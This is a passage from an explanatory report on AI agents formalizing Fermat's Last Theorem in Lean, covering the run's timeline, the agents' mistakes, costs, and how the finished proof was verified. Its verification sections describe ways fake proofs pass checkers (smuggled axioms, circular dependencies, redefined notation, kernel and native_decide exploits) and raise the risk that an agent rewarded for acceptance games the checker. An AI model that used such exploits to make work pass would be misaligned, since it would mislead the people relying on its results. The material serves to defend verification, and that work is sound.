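The card for Huang's theorem above has a *proof-sketch*, a complete Lean proof that may import cards nobody has proved yet. One imported card states that a certain matrix for the whole cube has the eigenvalues √n and −√n, each 2ⁿ⁻¹ times. Another is Cauchy's interlace theorem, which compares the eigenvalues of a matrix with those of the smaller matrix left after deleting some rows and the matching columns. If 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners are chosen and only their rows and columns are kept, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest of the original, which is √n. By `max_degree_ge_lambda_max`, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

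The platform could accept this sketch while the imported cards were still open. Once all those cards have proofs, it marks Huang's theorem as proved without further work from an agent. If Huang's theorem was the last unproved part of a larger theorem, it marks that theorem as proved too.

In the same project, one agent's sketch imported a card called `gotsman_linial`, which another agent disproved. The first agent could not edit the card, so it posted a new one with the missing boundary condition, which led to a proof of the whole branch. In the FLT run, an agent's note from day 9 mentions a card "P2 v6", presumably the sixth version of a statement.

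### The timeline

Anthropic has published a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. All times are US Eastern, and the counts are totals at that point.

| Day | What the agents proved | Theorems so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 August) | The Taylor–Wiles primes exist | |
| 2 (8 August) | The Mazur case for points of order 19; Wiles's switch between the primes 3 and 5 | about 2,100 |
| 5 (11 August) | The Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible (9:40 pm) | |
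| 6 (12 August) | | more than 10,000 |
| 8 (14 August) | The central step of Ribet's level lowering | |
| 9 (15 August) | Sixteen steps of the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which relates modular forms to point counts, with one result below them still open | |
| 10 (16 August) | A step of Langlands–Tunnell that an agent had expected to take weeks | |
| 11 (17 August) | Langlands–Tunnell (11:05 am); modularity lifting, Ribet's theorem and FLT (10 pm) | about 30,300 |

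The agents worked through the proof out of its written order. On the first day, they proved that the Taylor–Wiles primes exist, which the argument needs only near the end of modularity lifting. The card for FLT itself was placed at the top of the tree later that day, after work on the parts below it had begun.

The count rose by about 1,000 a day at first and by nearly 4,000 a day after day 6. The count is only a rough guide to progress, because the agents decided how finely to divide a proof. Anthropic's graph, which covers only cards that FLT depends on, goes down on day 7 because the agents had rearranged the dependencies and FLT no longer depended on some of the proved theorems.

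Large parts of the proof stayed open until the end. At 10 pm on day 11, an agent proved the last open statement. The cards above it already had accepted proof-sketches, so the platform marked them as proved one after another. These included modularity lifting, Ribet's theorem and, at 10:00:57 pm, Fermat's Last Theorem.

Several agents then queried the platform to confirm this. One had just listed a step as open, based on an earlier reading, and was puzzled to find that the step now had a proof. At 10:25 pm a member of the team asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. In an update written that minute, an agent recommended the wording "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", because the platform had checked each card separately and nobody had yet compiled the proof as a whole.

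### Forecasts of weeks and proofs in hours

The agents often estimated how long a step would take, and some of these estimates were far too high. On the morning of day 5, they wrote in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks. At about 3:30 pm they lowered the estimate to between a few days and a week. They finished the argument about six hours later.

At noon on day 10, one agent passed another a step of the Langlands–Tunnell proof with an estimate of "weeks". The platform accepted a 7,300-line proof of the step at 2:16 pm, on the first try. The agent that wrote it explained that a proof it had written two days earlier "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". On day 4, the agents had estimated that Ribet's level lowering would take months. They finished it on the evening of day 11.

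Agents also saved time by noticing that they did not need a difficult result. In the Langlands–Tunnell part, one agent had argued that a certain operator was compact, in order to show that a space V of functions is finite-dimensional. It then remembered an argument of Roger Godement's that avoids compactness. Suppose that every function φ in V satisfies

|φ(x)| ≤ C‖φ‖

for every point x of a region D with finite volume, where C is fixed and ‖φ‖² is the integral of |φ|² over D. Take any k functions φ₁, …, φₖ in V that are orthonormal, meaning that each has norm 1 and they are perpendicular to one another. At a fixed point x, let s = |φ₁(x)|² + … + |φₖ(x)|². The combination of the φᵢ whose coefficients are the complex conjugates of the values φᵢ(x) has norm √s and takes the value s at x. The bound gives s ≤ C√s, hence s ≤ C². Integrating s over D gives k on the left and at most C² times the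 volume of D on the right. So k cannot be larger than C² · vol(D), and V has finite dimension.

At least one estimate was too low. On day 4, one agent thought that a lemma would take days. Another read the planned proof and saw that it used all of level lowering, which was still expected to take months. The second agent found a shortcut, but it worked only for the Frey curve, and the lemma covered every semistable curve.

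The agents probably based their estimates on how long such work takes people, since almost all the formalization they could have read about was done by people. But the published examples are a poor sample of the agents' estimates. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic selected for important moments and striking reactions, which would leave out steps that took as long as expected.

### Mistakes and how the agents caught them

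Some mistakes came from misremembered facts. On day 8 an agent was checking a test case for Ribet's argument and needed the class number h of a certain number system at the prime p = 11. It first recalled that h = 1. In such systems, each of the h classes has a whole number w, and the values of 1/w add up to (p − 1)/24, which is 5/12 for p = 11. A single class would require 1/w = 5/12, which is impossible for a whole number w. The agent noticed the mismatch and corrected h to 2, which fits the formula because 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

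Other mistakes got into the shared plan. On day 3 an agent claimed that all functions of a certain kind have power series whose coefficients have bounded denominators, and based a proof on this. A second agent pointed to the function 1/(pj + 1), where j is a basic modular function that starts with 1/q. Ignoring the later terms of j, this function is

1/(p/q + 1) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …

The denominators are growing powers of p, so the claim was false. The first agent checked the example and dropped its proof, although the theorem might still have been true.

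Correcting a false statement can quickly unblock all the results that depend on it. At 10:10 am on day 9, the agents found that a card they called K1 was false as written. They corrected it, and by 12:54 pm they had proved the branch that depended on it.

A review went wrong on the evening of day 11 through an error that is easy to make. An agent had already approved a lemma as a reviewer when another agent objected. Two and a half hours earlier, the first agent had noticed the same kind of error in its own work and fixed it.

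The lemma concerned higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves, but the problem can be seen on an elliptic curve. Let f and g be two maps from the curve to itself. If f(2P) = g(2P) for every point P, where 2P means P + P, then f = g, because every point on the curve is 2P for some P when coordinates may be complex numbers. One can therefore cancel doubling when it is applied before f and g.

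The reviewer had used this rule in a case where doubling came last. There one knows only that 2f(P) = 2g(P), and f and g can differ. On the Frey curve, for instance, let T be the point (0, 0), for which 2T = 0. Take f(P) = P and g(P) = P + T. Then

2g(P) = 2P + 2T = 2P = 2f(P),

but f and g disagree at every point.

The reviewer then looked for a way to save the lemma. Cancelling is valid if f and g both respect addition. The difference h(P) = f(P) − g(P) then also respects addition, so h sends 0 to 0. Since 2h(P) is always 0, h can take only four values. The curve is in one piece, so a continuous map from it to four separate points must be constant. Therefore h is 0 everywhere, and f = g. But the lemma was false as written, because it also allowed maps that do not respect addition, such as g above, which sends 0 to T. The agent wrote "I MISSED this" and decided to post a correction at once.

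This was about an hour and a half before the agents finished proving FLT. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so the error could not have led to a false proof of FLT, but the agents could have spent hours trying to prove the lemma. Earlier the same day, another false lemma had passed one review before a second agent found a counterexample, so a single agent's approval was not very reliable. The agents did better when they calculated an example or asked another agent to check.

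### Totals and cost

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. Fewer than 3% went unused, although this figure excludes statements that the agents abandoned or disproved. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The code has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate.

The run produced about six billion output tokens (the short pieces of text a language model generates), or about 460 for every line of the finished code. A typical line of Lean needs far fewer, so most of the output must have been reasoning, plans, reviews and discarded drafts.

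Anthropic has not given a cost. Commentators on the announcement used a price of $50 per million output tokens, which they took to be what customers pay for Fable 5.1. On that assumption,

6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000,

or about $10 for each theorem in the final proof.

This estimate leaves out input tokens, the text the agents read. Agents read much more than they write because each step may require going back over earlier messages, files and error reports. Providers charge less for input, and less again for text the model has recently processed, so the total depends heavily on details that Anthropic has not published. If, for illustration, the agents read 50 tokens for each one they wrote, at an average of $1 per million, the input would cost another $300,000 and double the estimate.

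The failed attempts, the computers that compiled the code and the team's salaries would add to the cost. But running its own model presumably costs Anthropic less than it charges customers. A few hundred thousand dollars is a reasonable guess for the output alone, but not for the whole effort.

Buzzard wondered in his Xena post whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because his grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and for a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document.

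### Vinogradov's theorem on three subscriptions

Formalizing a smaller theorem costs far less. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers used three personal Claude Max subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three-primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

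The proof uses the circle method of Hardy and Littlewood, which turns a counting problem into an integral. For a given odd number N, let S(α) be the sum of e^(2πipα) over all primes p up to N. The number of ways to write N as an ordered sum of three primes is

∫₀¹ S(α)³ e^(−2πiNα) dα.

Multiplying out the cube gives one term for each triple of primes. The integral of that term is 1 if the three primes add up to N and 0 otherwise, so the whole integral counts the triples that add up to N. The hard part is to show that this count is positive when N is large and odd. Most of the integral comes from α close to fractions with small denominators, where the distribution of primes is well understood. The proof has to show that the contribution from all other α is too small to cancel this.

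Chen and colleagues price a Max subscription at roughly $200 a month, so three cost about $600 for the full month. They report similar costs for four projects that contributors completed on Prove2Me between mid-June and the end of July 2026. In one, six agents on two subscriptions formalized material from the textbook *Bandit Algorithms* in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines for about $400. They compare this with a project by Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues that used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 of computing to formalize a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines.

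These figures exaggerate the difference. Gloeckle's estimate is for metered use, while a subscription has a flat price whatever the computing costs the provider. The projects also used different books and models. Still, a small group with ordinary subscriptions can now formalize a substantial theorem if somebody has already written out a good proof. But FLT depends on thousands of pages, far more than the textbook chapter or two needed for Vinogradov's proof.

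### Other large formalizations by AI in 2026

FLT was the biggest of several such projects that year. On 20 May, ChatGPT disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Buzzard describes the formalization of this disproof in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). Within a week, a system built by the company Logical Intelligence had formalized ChatGPT's paper, but the formalization assumed a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages.

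That proof needs global class field theory, part of the subject that Best and colleagues had avoided in their work on regular primes. Formalizing it had "seemed like a fantasy" to Buzzard in 2025. On 26 June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean proof of the counterexample with no such assumption. He had guided OpenAI's model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks. The FLT proof came seven weeks later, was about eleven times as long, and took roughly half the time.

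AI also made short formalizations routine. In a finite group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity. Some 60 years earlier, Alexander Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes, a geometric version of groups. In July, Sol found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard received a 12-page explanation written by AI and refused to read it until he had a Lean proof. Four hours later, he had a 1,076-line proof by Claude Fable. He checked it in less than five minutes because the statement used only definitions from Mathlib.

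In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe applying AutoformBot, a system that coordinates thousands of agents, to 26 open-access textbooks. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by AI. Around 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Anthropic called the FLT proof the largest ever written in Lean, but it held that record for less than three months. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean version, published the same day, has 17 million lines.

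Much of the work in these projects is building theory that Mathlib lacks. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested AI agents on this work with 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians wrote the formal statement for each task, and the agents received the written proof but had to supply the missing definitions and lemmas. The agents' success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether they could build this supporting material. This fits the FLT run, where the agents could work in algebra, geometry and analysis at once but had to develop much of each subject before they could use it.

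Stating modern theorems is a separate difficulty. On 13 August, the seventh day of the FLT run, Buzzard announced a dataset of 50 Lean statements in Xena's *The Annals Challenge*. The statements cover about a fifth of the papers that the *Annals of Mathematics* has published since 2020, and his team had to add many definitions to Mathlib to write them. Many of the other papers use objects that Mathlib does not yet define, such as the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold. Anthropic's agents had a goal that anyone can read in one line, but for most of these papers somebody would first have to write the definitions and check that they match what mathematicians intend.

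## Checking that a finished proof is a proof

Reading the FLT proof at ten seconds a line would take about nineteen years of full-time work, so nobody will referee it in the usual way. People read the statement of the theorem, which is short, and programs check the rest. How thorough the programs must be depends on where the code came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if no AI intends harm, because an agent that gets credit whenever a program accepts its file may hit on a file that passes without proving anything.

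### Reading the statement and building the code

The first check is to read the final statement, which takes a few minutes for Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT). A statement can compile and still be wrong, like the version of FLT in the November 2026 Xena post, which does not exclude zero.

The second check is to build the code from source, which shows that Lean's kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, given whatever the file imports. It also rules out code that works only on its author's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the FLT proof, he put it in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer) because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

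The code compiled on that machine, though Xena reports that it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. Anthropic says a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on similar hardware. The code is public, but few people have a computer that can build it.

### Missing proofs and extra axioms

A text search for `sorry` takes seconds and finds most unfinished proofs. It can miss a theorem that depends on an unfinished proof in another library, or on a command that leaves a gap without using the word. Lean users discussed a DeepSeek model's proof that was wrongly counted as a success (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). The proof involved `apply?`, a command that searches the library for useful theorems. A tool that replays finished proofs through the kernel did not catch the error, but printing the axioms the proof depended on would have.

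The command `#print axioms` is therefore the better test. It also finds assumptions that contain no `sorry` at all:

```lean
import Mathlib

axiom wiles : FermatLastTheorem

theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := wiles

#print axioms flt
```

This file compiles without a warning, and `flt` has the right statement. The only sign of trouble is that `wiles` appears in the list of axioms. For the actual FLT proof, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

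The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even when its proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about remainders that depends on two of the three standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on all three in Lean 4.36.0, because the newer release fills in a step with a different library fact. This change is harmless, since only an axiom outside the standard three is cause for concern.

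### From "Proved" to a complete build

When Prove2Me marked FLT as proved on 17 August, it had checked each card separately, so nobody could yet run `#print axioms` on the whole proof. The complete proof existed only as records of which card depended on which. If those records were wrong, every card could pass its check without the theorem being proved.

Circular reasoning is the simplest example. Suppose two cards both state that 0 = 1:

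```lean
-- checked with only the statement of cardB available
theorem cardA : 0 = 1 := cardB

-- checked with only the statement of cardA available
theorem cardB : 0 = 1 := cardA
```

Each proof is fine on its own, but together they prove nothing. Lean would reject them in a single project, where one theorem has to come before the other.

One of the agents described the planned recheck that night. The plan was to fetch the whole tree again, recompile it away from the platform, compare each proof with its card's statement, and confirm that each proof used only the three standard axioms and the cards it declared. The recheck would also look for circular dependencies and for chains of dependencies that never reach a finished proof. The team recompiled all 29,511 cards the next morning.

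A day later they built the whole tree as one Lean project. The agent had expected this to require about a week of removing duplicates. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. It also derives Mathlib's version of the statement, so readers can check whichever version they find easier to understand.

### Comparing the statement and replaying the proof

The checks so far run inside Lean, alongside the code they examine. Lean lets users write new notation and tactics, which is useful but gives a malicious user a lot of power. For example, a file could redefine ≠ so that x ≠ y is always true. The last line of the FLT statement would look the same but have a trivial proof. A file can also run a program that adds a theorem to Lean's records without sending its proof to the kernel.

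Comparator is a tool for dealing with such files. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, wrote it for AI mathematics competitions. The user supplies a trusted reference file, called a challenge, which for FLT can be as short as this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := by
  sorry
```

The other party supplies a solution, a file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then works as follows:

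1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports them to a plain data format.
2. It confirms that the two statements are identical, including every definition they use, directly or indirectly. A new meaning for ≠ or for `FermatLastTheorem` would show up here.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms on a list that the user has approved.
4. It sends the whole exported proof through Lean's kernel again, from the beginning.

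The export matters because Lean's ordinary compiled files can carry corrupt data. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) contains a short fake proof of FLT with a clean list of axioms. The proof put the number −2³² into memory, labelled it a natural number and passed it directly to the kernel. The kernel's fast arithmetic then evaluated both "this number is at most 2⁶³ − 1" and "2⁶³ − 1 is less than this number" as false. One of these must be true for any natural number, so this is a contradiction, and any statement, including FLT, follows from it. The fake passed SafeVerify, an older tool that, as Rute (2025) describes it, also compares statements, checks axioms and replays proofs. Comparator's own process avoids loading compiled files to prevent such attacks.

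For FLT, the reference file imported only Mathlib. Anthropic ran comparator, which confirmed the statement and the axioms and replayed the entire 13-million-line proof. Buzzard ran it separately and got the same result. He told Anthropic that the code proves FLT "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

Comparator gives weaker guarantees when the challenge leaves a definition open for the solver. For example, a challenge might require the solver to supply a statement S and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The solver is meant to fill in "true" or "false", but can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step, so a person has to look at the answer. The FLT challenge leaves no definitions open, so it doesn't have this problem.

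### A second kernel

Everything so far depends on one kernel. If that kernel has a bug, a false proof can pass no matter how often people replay it. The usual remedy is to also check the proof with a kernel someone else wrote, since the two are less likely to have the same bug.

Lean 4, the current version of the language, had only one complete kernel until Mario Carneiro wrote another. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that the new kernel ran 20% to 50% slower than the original and could check all of Mathlib. Anthropic checked the FLT proof with nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and it accepted every declaration. Anthropic had modified nanoda slightly for speed, which makes the test a little less independent, but the company published the changes and says they don't alter nanoda's rules.

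### A proof of FLT that fits in the margin

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny Lean file containing a “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem. The file compiles in Lean 4.33.1, contains no `sorry`, and gets the blue check marks that Lean's editor shows next to a proved theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how it works.

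Lean can evaluate an expression in the kernel, using the definitions, or it can compile the definitions into machine code and run that, which is much faster. For some functions, the library supplies separate machine code, which should behave exactly like the definition. The company found that the two behaved differently for a function that takes a string, a position and a length and returns the corresponding part of the string.

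Let s be the string "a truly marvelous proof", and let t be the one-byte part of s that starts at an astronomically large position. No such part exists, so by the definition t is the empty string. The compiled code returned all of s instead. A tactic called `native_decide` lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so the file could prove

t = "" and t = s.

It follows that s is empty. But s is plainly not empty, and from this contradiction Lean can derive any statement, including FLT.

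The file passes the first three checks, since it has the right statement, builds without errors and has no unfinished proofs. It fails the fourth because `native_decide` records each result it takes from compiled code as a new axiom, and `#print axioms` lists one called `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` after the standard three. Comparator would reject the file for the same reason if its user had approved only the standard axioms. The kernel correctly derived FLT from a false assumption.

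Proofs by computation don't require trusting code outside the kernel. Gonthier had Rocq's kernel carry out the calculations for the Four Color Theorem, and Lean's `decide` tactic can work the same way. `native_decide` is faster, but using it requires trusting the compiler and all the separately written machine code in addition to the kernel.

Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the unsafe memory use about 90 minutes after the report, and another developer made the compiled code agree with the definition within five days.

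### Kernel bugs in 2026

Lean's kernel has also had bugs. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people found very few of them for years. Then AI models became good at finding bugs, and several turned up within weeks in the summer of 2026.

The best known case involves the Collatz conjecture, which is that you always reach 1 if you start with a positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with the help of AI, that contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix an hour after the report.

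The bug was in how the kernel handles new types. A Lean user defines a type by listing the ways to build its members. Some definitions use the new type inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees, and the kernel then constructs an auxiliary type. If a type had a parameter that none of its members used, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's code put a meaningless expression in that parameter's place. An earlier stage of Lean rejects such an expression in ordinary code, so the file contained a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel.

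The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the exploit also worked on comparator, because comparator replays proofs in the same kernel. Nanoda did check the expression, but a week-old version had a different bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

| Bug in Lean's kernel or the software under it | Who found it | Effect on nanoda |
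|---|---|---|
| Missing check on variables inside certain definitions (fixed 22 July) | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated; comparator was safe |
| Unchecked parameters of new types (fixed 28 July) | Ramana Kumar, with AI | An old version accepted the proof because of another bug |
| Answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Rejected the false proofs |
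| Missing check on whether a type is a statement | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Accepted the false proof |
| A 32-bit counter that could overflow and corrupt memory | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Unaffected |

The first entry comes from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), and the last three come from its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), published on 14 September. The equality bug shows how subtle these bugs can be. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test should never accept unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored positive results in groups. After finding a = b and b = c, it would also treat a and c as equal, even if testing that pair directly would have failed. The same comparison could therefore give different results at different times, and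 Selsam's agent built a type whose parts had been checked against inconsistent results. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has tested.

Researchers were still finding these bugs in August, when Anthropic ran its first checks, and one of them also affected nanoda. A false proof of FLT could therefore have passed both kernels in principle, but this is very unlikely. According to the release notes, Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input, and Anthropic's agents would have had to find and exploit one in the middle of a proof that otherwise follows the published literature. Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Running current kernels on the code would remove most of the remaining doubt.

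### Are more kernels the answer?

Lawrence Paulson, who helped port Harrison's library to Isabelle, drew a different conclusion from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on 30 July, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems follow a design by Robin Milner in which only a few basic rules can create an object of type "theorem". These systems don't need to store complete proofs, and people derive complicated constructions from simpler ones instead of building them into the kernel. Lean stores its proofs so that others can recheck them, which takes extra memory. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

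That last point was out of date within two days. De Moura's account of the Collatz bug, dated 1 August, mentions further kernel mistakes that Selsam had found with an AI, and nanoda caught all of them. People found these bugs by deliberately attacking the kernel, though, and no one had believed a false theorem because of them. Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel is harder to answer. In August, Breitner released a tool that constructs every kind of Lean type definition from five basic types, which suggests that a kernel could be much smaller.

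Lean's developers have mostly chosen to add kernels and prove them correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. In November, people used it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

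The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. This helps even though it looks circular, because to go unnoticed, a kernel bug would have to let through a false proof about con-leche in particular, and con-leche would then have to accept the same false theorems as the kernel. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain bugs, so Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

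De Moura warns that the current method for external kernels does not scale to projects as large as the FLT proof, because every change requires exporting the whole development and checking it again from the beginning. Nanoda did check the FLT proof, but only with Anthropic's speed improvements.

### What still has to be trusted

No kernel can show that Lean's logic is free of contradictions. The best evidence that it is comes from a comparison with set theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who translated ZFC into a type theory like Lean's, and translated a version of that type theory into ZFC with extra axioms. Under the extra axioms, there are *inaccessible cardinals*, infinities so large that the sets below one of them satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would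 therefore also be a contradiction in the stronger set theory, which set theorists have studied for decades without finding one. The correctness proof of con-leche also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent.

Comparator's documentation includes the operating system and the hardware among the things its users trust. Lean also depends on ordinary software libraries, such as GMP, which it uses for arithmetic with large numbers. Since September, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in older versions could lead it to accept something false. Random memory errors are less of a worry for FLT, because such errors would have had to produce an acceptance in Anthropic's build, in both kernels and again in Buzzard's run. But Buzzard used a machine that Anthropic lent him, so a determined sceptic would want to repeat the checks on a different one.

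The reader's understanding of the statement remains, and for FLT this is the easy part.

### What "checked in Lean" means for other theorems

For many other AI proofs, the statement is the weakest point. When someone says that a proof has been checked in Lean, Buzzard's November post on Xena suggested asking whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. He stressed that nobody had yet worked through all four questions for many of the papers OpenAI released in October, though he had no reason to expect failures.

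By his count, around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code fail the first question because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw a Lean file published alongside a paper could easily assume it did.

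The website Artificial Wasteland ran the same checks on its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the site also overstated what the code proved, which the kernels could not have detected.

Some statements are too long to check by a quick reading. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right.

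This evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. If a wrong definition left out one of the sporadic groups, the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the theorem would still be true if a wrong definition added a group that doesn't belong, so the proof would not reveal that mistake. A formal statement without a proof doesn't have even this evidence. One proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, and somebody has to read them to check that they are correct.

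## What the supporting theorems say and whether the code can be reused

Lean checked all 29,511 theorems in Anthropic's proof of FLT, but anyone who wants to use one of them elsewhere still has to find out what it states. Comparator confirmed only the statement of the final theorem. For the supporting theorems, the agents could choose any statements that helped prove FLT, and they often chose narrow ones.

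### Famous theorems in narrow versions

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the code with the project at Imperial College London. In its answer, which Anthropic published in part, Claude wrote that the code's "Ribet", "Wiles", "Mazur" and "Langlands–Tunnell" are restricted versions of those theorems. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite any of them as a formalization of the general theorem.

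| Theorem | General version | What the proof of FLT needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur | A list of the 15 groups that the rational points of finite order on an elliptic curve with rational coefficients can form | The Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible |
| Langlands–Tunnell | Two-dimensional complex Galois representations with a solvable group of matrices come from automorphic forms, which generalize modular forms | Irreducible mod 3 representations of certain elliptic curves are modular |
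| Wiles | Every semistable elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular | The Frey curve is modular |
| Ribet | One can remove suitable primes from the level of any irreducible modular mod p representation | The Frey curve's representation comes from a form of level 2 |

A theorem that is only about Frey curves is useless outside the proof of FLT. Every Frey curve comes from a counterexample to FLT, and there are none, so the theorem applies to no curve, just as `too_easy` has contradictory hypotheses and never applies. The agents proved these theorems without assuming FLT, so they didn't cheat. But now that FLT is proved, anyone can prove any claim about Frey curves in a few lines.

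The restriction matters even for equations very similar to Fermat's, such as xᵖ + yᵖ = 3zᵖ with p a prime and at least 11. A solution in nonzero integers without a common factor would give a curve like the Frey curve. The exponent of 3 in its minimal discriminant would be 2 plus a multiple of p, so level lowering would leave both 2 and 3 in the level. X₀(6) has genus 0, just like X₀(2), so there is no suitable form of level 6 and hence no solution. With general versions of the theorems by Mazur, Wiles and Ribet, a formalizer could probably write this up in a short file. A version of Ribet's theorem for Frey packages doesn't help, because a Frey package contains a solution of Fermat's own equation.

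Wiles's switch between the primes 3 and 5 uses a second elliptic curve that does not come from a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, so the code for the results at the prime 3 must be general enough to cover that curve too.

### What "modular" means in the code

Two days after the release, Asher published an audit that compares parts of the code with the papers behind it. For each part, one AI agent compared the paper's statements and constructions with the Lean code and reported the differences. A second agent checked the report against the papers and the code, challenged apparent mismatches and looked for code the first had missed. Some results matched the literature closely, while others were narrower, used different definitions or put a construction behind an abstract interface. None of the differences showed a mathematical error in the papers or in Lean.

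This does not show that there are no errors, because Asher selected the parts to compare and two AI agents may overlook the same thing. But each comparison refers to a numbered result in a paper and a fixed version of the code, so readers can check it themselves.

Asher's clearest example is the definition of a modular elliptic curve. In Lean it starts from an equation W with integer coefficients and a level N. W is modular at level N if it meets these conditions:

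- `∃ f : CuspForm (CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma0 N) 2` requires a cusp form f of weight 2 and level N.
- `f.IsNormalizedEigenform` requires f to be a normalized eigenform.
- `∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → W.IsGoodPrimeFor p → ¬ p ∣ N →` limits the last condition to primes p that do not divide N and at which W does not degenerate.
- `ModularFormClass.qCoeff f p = (W.apOfModel p : ℂ)` requires the coefficient of qᵖ in f to equal t(p), the number that comes from counting points modulo p.

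An elliptic curve with rational coefficients is then modular if it has an equation W that is modular at some level N greater than 0. Level 0 is excluded because every prime divides 0, so the last condition would never apply and the definition would place no constraint on the curve.

Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define modular elliptic curves geometrically, through several equivalent properties. One is that there is a nonconstant map, defined over the rational numbers, from X₀(N) to the curve, where N is the curve's conductor.

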